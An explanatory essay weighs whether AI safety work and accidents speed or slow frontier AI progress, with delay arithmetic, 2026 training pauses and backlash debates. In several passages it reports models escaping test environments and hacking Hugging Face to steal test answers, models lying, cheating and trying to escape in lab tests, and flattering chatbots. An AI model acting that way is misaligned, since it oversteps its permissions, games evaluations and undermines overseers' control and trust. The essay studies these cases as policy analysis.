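# How safety failures and public backlash can slow AI progress

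## How a safety failure could slow AI, step by step

Companies that build artificial intelligence spend some of their staff, computing power and time testing models for dangerous abilities and watching them for bad behaviour, and they sometimes hold a model back. This safety work may prevent delays, although most people think of it as slowing development, since an engineer who builds a monitoring tool is not building a stronger model that week. A serious accident could slow AI through lawsuits, new laws, nervous customers and halted projects, as many people believe the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island slowed American nuclear power. If safety work prevents such accidents, it protects the pace of AI development as well as the public.

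Would less safety work slow AI progress? A safety failure here means an event in which an AI system, or its developer's carelessness, causes harm or a clear near miss. The pace of progress is how fast the capability of the best existing models rises.

The answer depends on a comparison with a world nobody observes, one with the same researchers, chips and money but less safety work. Developers in that world would save time, and they would presumably also have more failures. Say that the cut in safety work saves *s* months of development a year, that it raises the yearly chance of a serious failure by *p*, and that such a failure sets the best models back by *d* months. Less safety work then slows AI only if

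*p* × *d* > *s*.

Suppose the cut saves one month a year. If a serious failure would delay progress by six months, the cut slows progress overall once it adds more than about 17 percentage points to the yearly risk. If a failure would cause a delay of only two weeks, the cut still saves time even when it makes a failure certain, though this calculation leaves out the harm to victims. Nobody knows *p* or *d* with any precision. The saving is a little easier to estimate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the models it covers.

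Even when AI work does slow down, the cause is hard to identify. OpenAI slowed its work in August 2026 both because its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July and because early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. The evidence about Astra might have been enough on its own. In November, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, delayed training its next model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no incident lay behind the delay, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). But Johnson (2026) points out in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the delay followed a summer in which models from several companies had escaped their test environments. A count of pauses caused by accidents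 will therefore be too high if it includes every pause, and may be too low if it excludes every pause that a company calls "proactive".

### Capability, release and adoption

An accident can slow one kind of AI progress without slowing others. Capability is what the best existing models can do, whether or not the public can use them. Release is when, and on what terms, a developer lets outsiders use a model. Adoption is how widely people and organisations then use it. Researchers measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, though they often cannot run them on models that a company keeps to itself. They can track release through launch dates, prices and restrictions, and adoption through surveys and economic statistics. Money and computing power are inputs to all three, but their supply need not rise or fall at the same time as any of them.

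*AI as Normal Technology*, a project by the computer scientist Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, similarly distinguishes between invention, innovation and diffusion. In examples from a review in the online legal journal Jotwell, a new version of a language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. The gaps between these stages can be large. Narayanan contrasts the headline figure of 40% of US adults using generative AI with an estimate that it took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours.

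Narayanan also argues that the pace of adoption limits the pace of innovation, because AI has used up what it can learn from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. If so, an accident that scares off users could eventually slow improvements in AI's capabilities as well. This seems plausible for robots and cars, but less so for programming or mathematics, where developers can set practice problems and check the answers by computer.

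A company can hold back a release while its research carries on. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar", and reports that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. Seven weeks later, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, the new model scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before it held back GPT-6.1, so the example is imperfect, but work on that family of models clearly went on.

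OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets separate conditions for releasing a model and for developing it. If a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability, OpenAI can't release it until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development, even if nobody plans to release it.

### How developers make a frontier model

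A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability. The developer starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection and stores what it has learned in numbers called weights. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that human raters or an automatic check scored highly. Staff test the model's abilities and dangers before release, although some testing happens throughout the process.

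A training pause, a developer's temporary stop to some or all of its training, can affect any of these stages. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while smaller-scale training continued. Anthropic delayed pretraining from November to January.

News reports often confuse these stages. Johnson describes Anthropic's six weeks as a delay to the release of its latest model, but the passage from Amodei that StanislavKrym reproduces is about pretraining the next one. Anthropic also held back some releases, but that was because its classifiers, the filters that catch misuse, were not yet good enough. Delaying pretraining slows progress more directly than holding back a finished model, though customers feel the effect months later, if they notice it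 at all, rather than immediately.

### From failure to slowdown

An accident has little effect on the pace of AI progress unless each of several things happens next. The public has to hear about it and blame somebody. Someone then has to respond in a way that stops some activity, and stopping it has to reduce frontier research. Finally, developers must not make up the lost time afterwards.

Less care should mean more failures if, as Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. But the relation is loose, because a careless developer can be lucky for years. Safety work also uncovers problems, since a company with good monitoring will find near misses that another company would never notice.

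The public learned of several incidents in 2026 because the developers disclosed them. In August, for instance, Meta revealed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The same accident might not have caused a scandal at a company that monitored its models less closely or kept quiet.

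People may then blame someone other than the developer. Meta's model had reached the internet through a mistake by an independent testing company. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it can be unclear whether to attribute an incident to an AI system or to its user, owner or manufacturer. It cites a count of 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. When a criminal uses a chatbot for fraud, people may well be angrier at the criminal than at the company behind the chatbot.

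How often does anyone respond? Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, took 9,705 records from three databases of AI incidents, each with one news article, and used a language model to extract and sort the responses. For 29% of the records the model found no response. That share ran from 5% in one database to 35% in another, and it includes articles that did not describe an AI incident at all, so it is a rough guide at best. Among the records that did contain a response, the three databases gave these ranges:

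| Type of response | Share of records with a response |
|---|---|
| Legal, regulatory or police action | 33.5–44.6% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of a system or its use | 19.5–25.2% |
| Denial or avoidance by those responsible | 3.3–4.4% |

Journalists report lawsuits and fines more often than quiet repairs inside a company, so the share for legal action is probably too high. The share for denial is probably too low, because a company that stays silent rarely makes the news. Some of the legal action also falls on users, such as the fine on two lawyers and their firm for filing court papers with citations that ChatGPT had invented. The classification has no separate category for halting training, the response that matters most here.

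Each of the possible responders can also respond in ways that do little to slow AI. A company may fix the fault and carry on, or relax its rules because a rival has. AiNews quotes a clause in which OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Customers may stay because they have nothing better to switch to. Courts can take years and then award money. Governments can investigate or pass a moratorium (a legal ban on building, training or releasing something), but a bill may never become law. Investors are hard to predict. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced its delay. Investors were reacting to a precaution, with no accident involved, so the rise is weak evidence about how shareholders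 would react to a disaster.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a more theoretical reason to doubt this link. It models a race between AI developers in which the loser gets almost nothing. Each developer compares the outcome of leading with the outcome of following. A disaster would hurt the leader and the follower equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison. A warning shot, meaning an accident or near miss short of catastrophe that people widely take as evidence of a larger danger, may therefore convince everyone that disaster would be worse than they had thought without weakening their incentive to race. It can even speed up the race if a developer believes it is safer than its rival and so wants to get there first. The result changes if the accident leads governments to impose liability on developers. It also depends heavily on the winner taking nearly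 everything, which is a strong assumption for an industry where several companies sell similar products.

Even when a safety failure provokes a response, that response may not slow AI progress. In 2023, a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information. Italy's data protection authority temporarily limited OpenAI's processing of Italian users' data and gave the company 20 days to report what it had done about the problem. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, remedied several of the violations and reopened the service that spring, according to Popchanovska and colleagues. The failure was followed by publicity, blame and a response, in that order, but the response only stopped access to ChatGPT in one country.

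A stop that does reach training delays progress by less than its full length if researchers use the time to plan the next run or try out ideas on smaller models. Afterwards the company can use newer chips and better methods to catch up. Lasting changes are harder to make up for. A two-week pause sets the schedule back once, but a monitoring system that uses computing power every day, or a permanent transfer of staff, leaves less for capability work from then on. Nolan reports that, according to Amodei, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and is moving more than 100 others. Those transfers may eventually slow the company more than the six weeks.

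### One company or the whole industry

A firm-specific slowdown delays the company that failed while its rivals carry on or gain. An industry-wide slowdown also delays companies that did not fail. The difference matters because the pace of AI progress is measured by the best model from any company. If the leader stops for six weeks while a rival one month behind keeps working at the same speed, the rival reaches the leader's level after a month and the frontier starts advancing again. The frontier is delayed by one month, and a closer rival would make that delay shorter. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" for Anthropic because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but this closeness also makes the pause a much smaller loss for AI as a whole.

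*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as making safety something AI companies compete on. If that works, customers respond to an accident by moving to a more careful rival, and the industry keeps its momentum. An accident slows the whole industry only if there is spillover, in which blame, lost value or new rules spread from the company that failed to the others.

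Displacement is the movement of stopped work to another company or country, and it can undo even a national slowdown. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than that lead, and concludes that countries would probably have to agree on it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which they do. A rogue AI system takes down critical infrastructure and kills hundreds of people, governments recognise a warning shot, and countries including the United States and China limit the size of new training runs. In this scenario, every step from the failure to the slowdown happens, and the stopped work has nowhere else to go.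 The paper presents the scenario as plausible, but not as a forecast.

People who accept that such a chain is possible still disagree about how safety work affects the speed of AI progress. Some think it keeps progress fast. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that a single large disaster could undermine public trust and stall innovation. Others expect development to continue through accidents, because competition between companies and countries is too strong for anyone to stop for long. A third group thinks backlash, meaning organised or widespread public opposition that puts pressure on politicians, investors, customers or staff, grows out of concerns such as jobs and data centres, so a clean safety record would do little to calm it. Preventing small accidents might also make a large one more likely, since small ones teach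 people to take precautions. Much of this disagreement is about facts. Do blame and new rules spread to companies that did not fail, and do they affect training or only release? How much of the lost time do developers make up? Does public opposition rise after accidents, or does it change independently of them? Do small accidents lead to lasting precautions?

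## The case that safety work keeps AI progress fast

People who say that safety work speeds up AI often treat three separate claims as one. Safety work might prevent accidents that would force developers to stop. It might win customers and political goodwill, which bring in money and permission to build. Or its techniques might make the models more useful. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a careful company might gain customers even if accidents never halted anyone's research. The first claim bears most directly on the pace of progress, but it is also the hardest to check, because no AI accident has yet been as bad as the ones its supporters describe.

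### Avoiding a forced stop

CNAS made this argument in March 2025, while the Trump administration was drafting its AI Action Plan and reportedly preparing to dismantle the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tested advanced models. CNAS called dismantling it "a self-inflicted wound" for both progress and safety. It mainly compares AI with nuclear power. More than half of Americans supported building more nuclear power in the early 1970s, but nearly two-thirds opposed it by 1984. CNAS also cites a statistical association between the Three Mile Island accident and a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. Most Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI, so a disaster in cybersecurity, infrastructure or biotechnology could turn them firmly against it. Politicians might then respond with rules that stifle research.

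CNAS doesn't want heavy regulation before an accident either. It asks for government experts who can test models, a central system for reporting AI incidents, and a response plan that government and industry draw up together. The last two would help most after an accident. If a government understands what went wrong, it can write a rule against that specific fault and is less likely to restrict everything. Safety work, at least of this public kind, could therefore make a halt in AI development shorter as well as less likely.

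The forum essay *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* predicts "a near shutdown of AI research" if journalists could pin millions of deaths on a big technology company's AI lab. It is responding to the cynical argument that governments would shrug off an AI disaster because they did little to prepare for another pandemic after COVID killed millions. The essay argues that a pandemic is a natural event with nobody obvious to punish, whereas Three Mile Island gave the public an industry to blame. Strict regulation followed, even though the accident "didn't even conclusively kill any particular person". The essay compares the likely reaction to an AI disaster with America's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which was clumsy and partly misdirected, but also large and lasting. It also predicts that new organisations that wanted to build similar AI would face enormous costs,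 even if they had nothing to do with the accident.

One commenter adds that regulation would achieve little if anyone could build a dangerous system on an old laptop, but if it takes specialised hardware that only large corporations can afford, governments know whom to stop. Frontier training still takes large data centres, so this part of the argument looks sound for now.

The essay is about an extreme case, though, and its author doubts that it will happen, reasoning that an AI capable of such a disaster could probably wipe out humanity. Another commenter calls the title too confident and thinks a warning shot could just as plausibly speed AI up. A third agrees that a large disaster would bring strict rules, but considers small ones more likely and doubts that they would have the same effect. This last objection seems the most damaging, because most of the accidents that safety work prevents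 are presumably small, and it is hard to infer from an argument about millions of deaths how long small accidents would delay anyone.

One response to an accident may also lead to another. A company recalls a product, legislators pass a law, and other companies change their standards to comply. After a frightening enough failure, governments might agree to bans that nobody would have taken seriously a year earlier. Countries have held back from tempting technologies before, including human cloning, though in that case for ethical reasons and without an accident. But people can also respond with a patch. For example, a developer that penalises a model for lying may teach it to tell only the lies that nobody catches. Such a patch takes little time, so the accident would barely slow AI progress, and the danger would remain.

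### Customers and political goodwill

Fortune credits Anthropic's emphasis on caution with helping it gain large corporate customers, and Amodei told the magazine that "businesses value trust and reliability." Even Karpf (2026), a critic, writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic has had two profitable quarters in a row and is outcompeting OpenAI commercially. Revenue pays for chips and researchers, so a reputation for safety could eventually lead to better models. It is hard to tell how much of the success comes from caution, because Anthropic's models are also among the most capable, and customers may be paying for that.

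The political goodwill argument is that careful companies give governments less reason to intervene. In December 2022, a month after ChatGPT appeared, the Google executive James Manyika spoke publicly about the technology's "extraordinary range of risks". Curry (2022), in *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*, concluded from his remarks that regulators might step in if companies were careless. A commentary in Fortune (2026) makes a similar point about countries, arguing that clear rules can increase trust and adoption and that trust is "itself a competitive advantage".

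Anthropic's caution has attracted businesses, but it has also brought the company into conflict with the Trump administration, some of whose officials are openly hostile to its views on safety. The blog post *Two Anthropics* (2026) reports that the company's refusal to relax limits on military use led to a contracting dispute with the government and a court fight. Whether safety work earns political permission seems to depend a good deal on who is in office. Amodei has also admitted that the company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure, according to *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

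Amodei does not think companies can get this permission through better marketing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that people worry about AI because they correctly see that the risks are real, and that public concern is democratic accountability working as it should. He proposed rules, modelled on those for aircraft, that would require outside testing of the most powerful models and let the government block their release.

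Safety research can make AI more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its responses, came partly out of safety research and made chatbots much better at following instructions.

### The comparison with car brakes

Supporters of this view often compare safety work to brakes, which let a car go faster. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter used the same comparison in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) to defend patents, price agreements and other practices that shelter companies from competition. Many economists thought these practices held back production. Schumpeter replied that companies would not make risky long-term investments without some protection, just as cars travel "faster than they otherwise would because they are provided with brakes". He even thought that agreements between rivals during a depression might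 eventually produce more growth than an "uncontrolled onward rush" with catastrophes along the way.

In July 2023 Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, applied the comparison to AI, saying that good regulation is "sort of like having brakes on a car" and "actually lets you go faster, once you know that you're in control" (Fortune, *The White House's top A.I. official says regulation won't give China advantages*, 2023). The Harvard business professor Srinivasan said in *AI Governance* (2026) that "the fastest cars need the best brakes", and worried that organisations were adopting AI faster than anyone could work out which brakes it needed. The blog post *No Brakes, No Speed*, from flyingpenguin, adds a comparison with steam boilers, which exploded hundreds of times a year under self-certification. It calls for independent inspectors to certify every AI agent's containment and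 monitoring before anyone runs it, and argues that this system would be faster.

The comparison with brakes has some merit. A driver who can stop in time can drive faster, and a developer that can quickly detect and halt a misbehaving model can let it work longer without supervision. But brakes place almost no burden on a driver until they are used, while monitoring an AI model takes computing power every day. Prabhakar was also talking about regulation and Srinivasan about adoption, not about how fast the best models improve. And a developer's own safety work doesn't help it when another developer's accident leads the authorities to halt everyone's work.

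### When safety work pays for its own delay

The claim about forced stops turns the earlier comparison of delays round: when does safety work save more time than it takes? Let *C* be the delay that safety effort causes, *p*₀ the chance of a serious failure without that effort, *p*₁ the chance with it, and *D* the delay that a failure causes at the frontier. All of these should refer to the same period, such as a year or the development of one model. Safety effort preserves the pace of progress when

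*C* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *D*.

Suppose three weeks of safety work cut the chance of a failure from 30% to 20%. The right-hand side is then a tenth of *D*, so *D* must exceed 30 weeks. Out of a hundred models that each got three weeks of work, seventy would have had no failure anyway, twenty would fail despite the work, and ten would avoid a failure because of it. The time saved on those ten must exceed the 300 weeks spent on all hundred.

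The chance of failure stays well above zero in this example, which is realistic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei concedes that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero". Safety work can be worthwhile even if many failures still get through, because the inequality compares two chances.

Whether safety work saves time depends heavily on which work a developer does. Amodei warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that, under a rigid list of requirements, 95% of a company's compliance effort can go to requirements that turn out to matter very little. That would make *C* large and leave *p*₁ close to *p*₀. Returns also tend to diminish. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, assumes that each additional batch of safety training data prevents fewer accidents than the one before.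 If another three weeks of effort only cut the chance of a failure from 20% to 16%, *D* would have to exceed 75 weeks for those extra weeks to save time overall. A developer's first few weeks of safety work could therefore save time even if the next few don't.

*D* is harder to estimate. It can be much shorter than the stop if rivals carry on or the stopped company catches up. The table applies the three-week example to a 52-week stop. It assumes the Chinese developers are nine months behind, the midpoint of the 6 to 12 months that Amodei gives as the usual limit of the American lead.

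| What happens after the failure | Delay at the frontier (*D*) | Average delay avoided | Net effect of three weeks' safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer stops and nobody catches up | 52 weeks | 5.2 weeks | 2.2 weeks gained |
| American developers stop, Chinese ones continue | 39 weeks | 3.9 weeks | 0.9 weeks gained |
| Every developer stops, then makes up half the time | 26 weeks | 2.6 weeks | 0.4 weeks lost |
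| Only the leader stops, with a rival four weeks behind | 4 weeks | 0.4 weeks | 2.6 weeks lost |

These numbers are invented, but they show that the case for safety as a way to preserve speed is strong when a failure stops almost everyone for a long time and fails when only one company stops. The row about China also shows that CNAS is partly concerned with American progress rather than the pace of AI as a whole. It fears that an accident would let China overtake the United States, which would be nearly the worst outcome for American progress. China's continued work would limit the slowdown in AI as a whole, although Chinese developers might advance more slowly without American models to learn from.

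*C* can shrink in the same way. If only the leading developer spends three weeks on safety and its nearest rival is one week behind, the frontier is delayed by one week. A careful company may therefore lose its lead while hardly slowing AI progress.

Permanent rules may also matter more than temporary stops, and much of the worry about a nuclear-style backlash is about such rules. A law that made frontier research 10% slower would set it back a little over five weeks in the first year, far less than a 52-week stop. After six years the total delay would be more than 30 weeks, enough to justify the safety work in the example.

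### Careless rivals

Even if safety work preserves the pace for the industry as a whole, a single company may have little reason to pay for it. A careful developer bears all of *C*, and a careless one can still cause an accident that delays everybody. The careless company is also what economists call a free rider, because it spends nothing and still benefits when others prevent accidents.

Suppose that five developers each have a 7% chance of a serious failure in a given year, that their failures are independent, and that any one failure would delay all five. The chance of at least one failure is about 30%. If every developer spends three weeks on safety work that lowers its own chance to 4.4%, the combined chance falls to about 20%, as in the earlier example, and the work saves time on average if a failure would cause a delay of more than 30 weeks. If only one developer does the work, the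 combined chance falls to about 28.5%, and a failure would have to delay that developer by more than about three years for the work to save it time on average. Even if one developer made its own failure impossible, the combined chance would only fall to about 25%.

The example assumes that an accident at one company brings blame and new rules to every company. If it doesn't, each developer suffers for its own mistakes and has less reason to free ride, but its rivals carry on and the frontier barely slows. This makes it hard to argue both that accidents slow the whole of AI and that companies will be careful out of self-interest. When an accident at one company hurts the others more, safety work does more to protect the pace of progress, but the company paying for it gets a smaller share of the benefit.

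Tsoy finds a related gap in a model of the AI supply chain. One developer sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots answer customers' questions. When a chatbot gives bad advice, the agency bears the cost. The developer's safety training helps all the agencies, while an agency's own training helps only that agency. The developer gets back only some of this benefit through higher fees, so it may invest less in safety than would maximize the industry's total profits. The competing agencies generally invest too much by the same measure. A compulsory minimum level of safety raises safety investment, but a strict one cuts profits and might slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

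Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. It also has a single developer, so it doesn't show how rival developers would treat each other. Still, it gives a reason to expect too little safety work at the stage where one company's effort protects many others. Industries can try to fix this shortfall by policing themselves, as American nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island, or governments can set a minimum safety standard for every company.

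### The race to the top

Another solution is a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. Amodei writes that Anthropic's founders wanted to start one by showing "that it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially". If customers and talented researchers prefer the careful company, its rivals must become more careful to keep up. Regulators can also see from a leading company's precaution that it is practical for others. Once every developer adopts it, none gains an advantage by skipping it, and much of the free-rider problem goes away.

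Competition seems to push companies to fix faults that customers can see. In April 2025, after users complained that ChatGPT had become absurdly flattering, OpenAI's chief executive promised fixes as soon as possible, some of them the same day. The response was quick, but the repair was less impressive. Adler tested the chatbot's tendency to flatter in May and, in *Clear-Eyed AI*, called the results "extremely weird". Customers are much less able to judge whether a developer has secured its training computers or tested a model for knowledge of biological weapons. Those precautions bear on the accidents CNAS is worried about, and a company that neglects them may not lose sales until something goes wrong.

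Rivals can also be slow to copy safety practices. Anthropic has often cited its safety framework, a published policy that ties precautions to a model's dangerous abilities, as an example of the race to the top. Meta published its own framework 17 months after Anthropic's, a long delay in an industry where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Publishing a policy is also easier than following one. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argues for minimum safety practices to "lift up the floor" instead of relying on the race.

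Anthropic's example may not have caused the copying that did happen. *Two Anthropics* points out that all the companies faced pressure from regulators, which could also explain why their frameworks look alike. If so, the threat of regulation deserves some of the credit that Anthropic gives to competition. Karpf criticizes competition more bluntly, calling the present contest for market share and investors' money "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

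Amodei has moved some way towards the critics. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face without being asked to, he wrote in September 2026 that every frontier company should treat the incident as if it were its own failure. Similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and called on governments to require its competitors to do the same. By the end of November, Stanton reports, Amodei was warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. American legislation had largely stalled by then.

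Amodei had also stopped presenting safety as something that doesn't slow progress. The September essay says that companies must slow the improvement of their models, and that even an extra year or two to work on safety could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A delay that long is hard to justify as a way to keep progress fast. Even if an extra year cut the chance of a serious failure by 50 percentage points, waiting would save time on average only if the failure would set the frontier back by more than two years. Amodei's case for waiting rests on the harm that a failure would do to people.

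## The case that AI development continues despite accidents

If developers, customers and governments carry on after an accident, a careless company loses little time by having one. The delay *D* is then close to zero, and safety work takes more time than it saves. Some people who expect this are among those most frightened of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want governments to stop the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the book's website, they tell their allies not to wait for a disaster to make that happen. Models have already lied, cheated and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and they describe the world's response as "a collective shrug". They wrote that in August 2025, but a year later OpenAI paused some of its training, partly because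 of the Hugging Face hack.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that AI companies patch faults without understanding them. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. An AI company can't trace a model's bad behaviour like this, so it retrains the model until the behaviour becomes rare. Yudkowsky and Soares use the comparison to argue that the companies learn little from their mistakes, but it may also explain why those mistakes cause little delay. NASA flew no astronauts for more than 20 months after the fire, whereas OpenAI promised some of its fixes for ChatGPT's flattery within a day.

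### One accident, several lessons

People often take an accident as support for what they already believed. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. The day after OpenAI disclosed the hack, Kahn and Forlini (2026) collected reactions in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company tests models for AI developers, called the hack clear evidence that society doesn't know how to build such systems safely. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher, suspected a more ordinary failure of control in OpenAI's lab.

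Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted fewer restrictions on AI. American models had refused to help his staff analyse the attack, because analysing an attack resembles preparing one, so the company used a Chinese model that it could run on its own servers. Hugging Face hosts open models, which anyone can download and modify, so fewer restrictions would also suit its business. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University thought the United States should support open models that could compete with the Chinese ones. Robert Trager of Oxford expected governments to restrict open models instead.

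Agreeing on a response to an accident is harder when nobody knows who is to blame. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at the research institute RAND in which participants played the president's security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten more exercises, with 119 participants, about a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Even a pandemic that began with AI didn't lead these participants straight to a halt in AI development. They disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or go after the people misusing them, and the capability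 they most wanted was better surveillance for new diseases. Both sets of exercises were role-plays without voters or journalists, so they are weak evidence about what a frightened government would do.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to take advantage of this confusion. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, a company might say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the company might say that a smarter model would have noticed the trick. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that an attack by a superintelligence would leave no survivors. Any disaster that people can learn from would therefore involve a weaker system, and people could always say that it has little to do with superintelligence.

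Some campaigners for a pause in AI development say it is a myth that a disaster would help their cause. They argue that an accident alarms people only if they already have some idea of what it would mean. Suppose an AI system running intensive care machines killed thousands of patients. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update, and much of the public would have lost interest by the time investigators found the real cause.

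### How organisations get used to failure

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the phrase "normalization of deviance" to describe how people come to accept an unsafe practice because it hasn't yet caused a disaster. She developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets argued against flying in freezing weather, because rubber seals called O-rings might fail. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had seen erosion of the seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The launch schedule had also slipped several times, and the pressure to fly gradually reversed the burden of proof, so that by 1986 anyone who wanted to wait had to show that a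 launch was unsafe, whereas engineers had once had to show that it was safe.

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies work under similar conditions. A company that fears falling behind starts to see safety tests as obstacles. When a model passes its tests and causes no disaster after release, staff take this as proof that the tests were good enough, which makes it harder to ask for stricter ones next time. Safety researchers may find a problem that the people who decide on releases never hear about or feel free to ignore. Outsiders provide little check, because the companies largely write and enforce their own safety policies. Before the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, Boeing's employees similarly did much of the certification work that the aviation regulator nominally oversaw. In this account, a company can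 drift towards an accident even when it completes every safety procedure and nobody is reckless.

The public may also get used to failures. In *The Lemoine Effect*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a pattern they name after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. The most easily alarmed person raises each worry too early, and everyone else rightly dismisses it. By the time better technology makes the worry more reasonable, people have learned not to take it seriously.

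Barkett and colleagues admit they can't prove that AI companies are drifting in this way. They chose three famous disasters because investigators had documented them well, so their cases can't show how often such drift ends in disaster. A company that revises its safety policy may be getting used to danger, or it may be learning. The researchers suggest checking what prompts the revision. A company that is learning should change its policy after new safety findings, while one that is drifting should loosen it after a rival's release. Nobody has yet run this test across the industry.

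Their examples also support only part of the case that accidents cause little delay. The shuttle kept flying despite damaged seals, but the loss of *Challenger* grounded it for more than two and a half years. If AI companies resemble NASA, near misses may barely slow them until one of the failures they have been tolerating stops development.

### The price of stopping

Even people who agree that an accident was serious may think it would cost too much to stop. Soares made this argument in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022). He had advised people worried about AI to use the COVID-19 pandemic as practice by campaigning against gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Researchers still dispute whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, but the possibility alone seemed a strong reason to restrict such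 work. Few scientists did it, and hardly anyone made money from it. Yet Soares reported that the campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing", and he expected restricting AI to be much harder because the economic forces behind it are enormous.

Critics who replied to Soares's essay on the forum LessWrong thought he had concluded too much from one example. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, pointed out that governments can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one. Another commenter suggested the slow spread of nuclear weapons as a counterexample, since many countries had strong reasons to want them. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep those weapons from others and could pressure smaller countries, whereas today the two leading powers in AI are racing each other. A third commenter recalled research by Anders Sandberg, who found that bans are easy "as long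 as nobody really wants" the banned thing. Chemical weapons, for instance, had limited military use, and manufacturers could replace the gases that damaged the ozone layer. People clearly do want frontier AI, so it doesn't meet that condition.

Some replies relied on developers instead of governments, because developers can stop their own work without waiting for a law, as OpenAI did in August 2026. But a developer that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, and governments have the same problem. In September, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. An accident would have to be extraordinarily bad to change the mind of an official who believes this.

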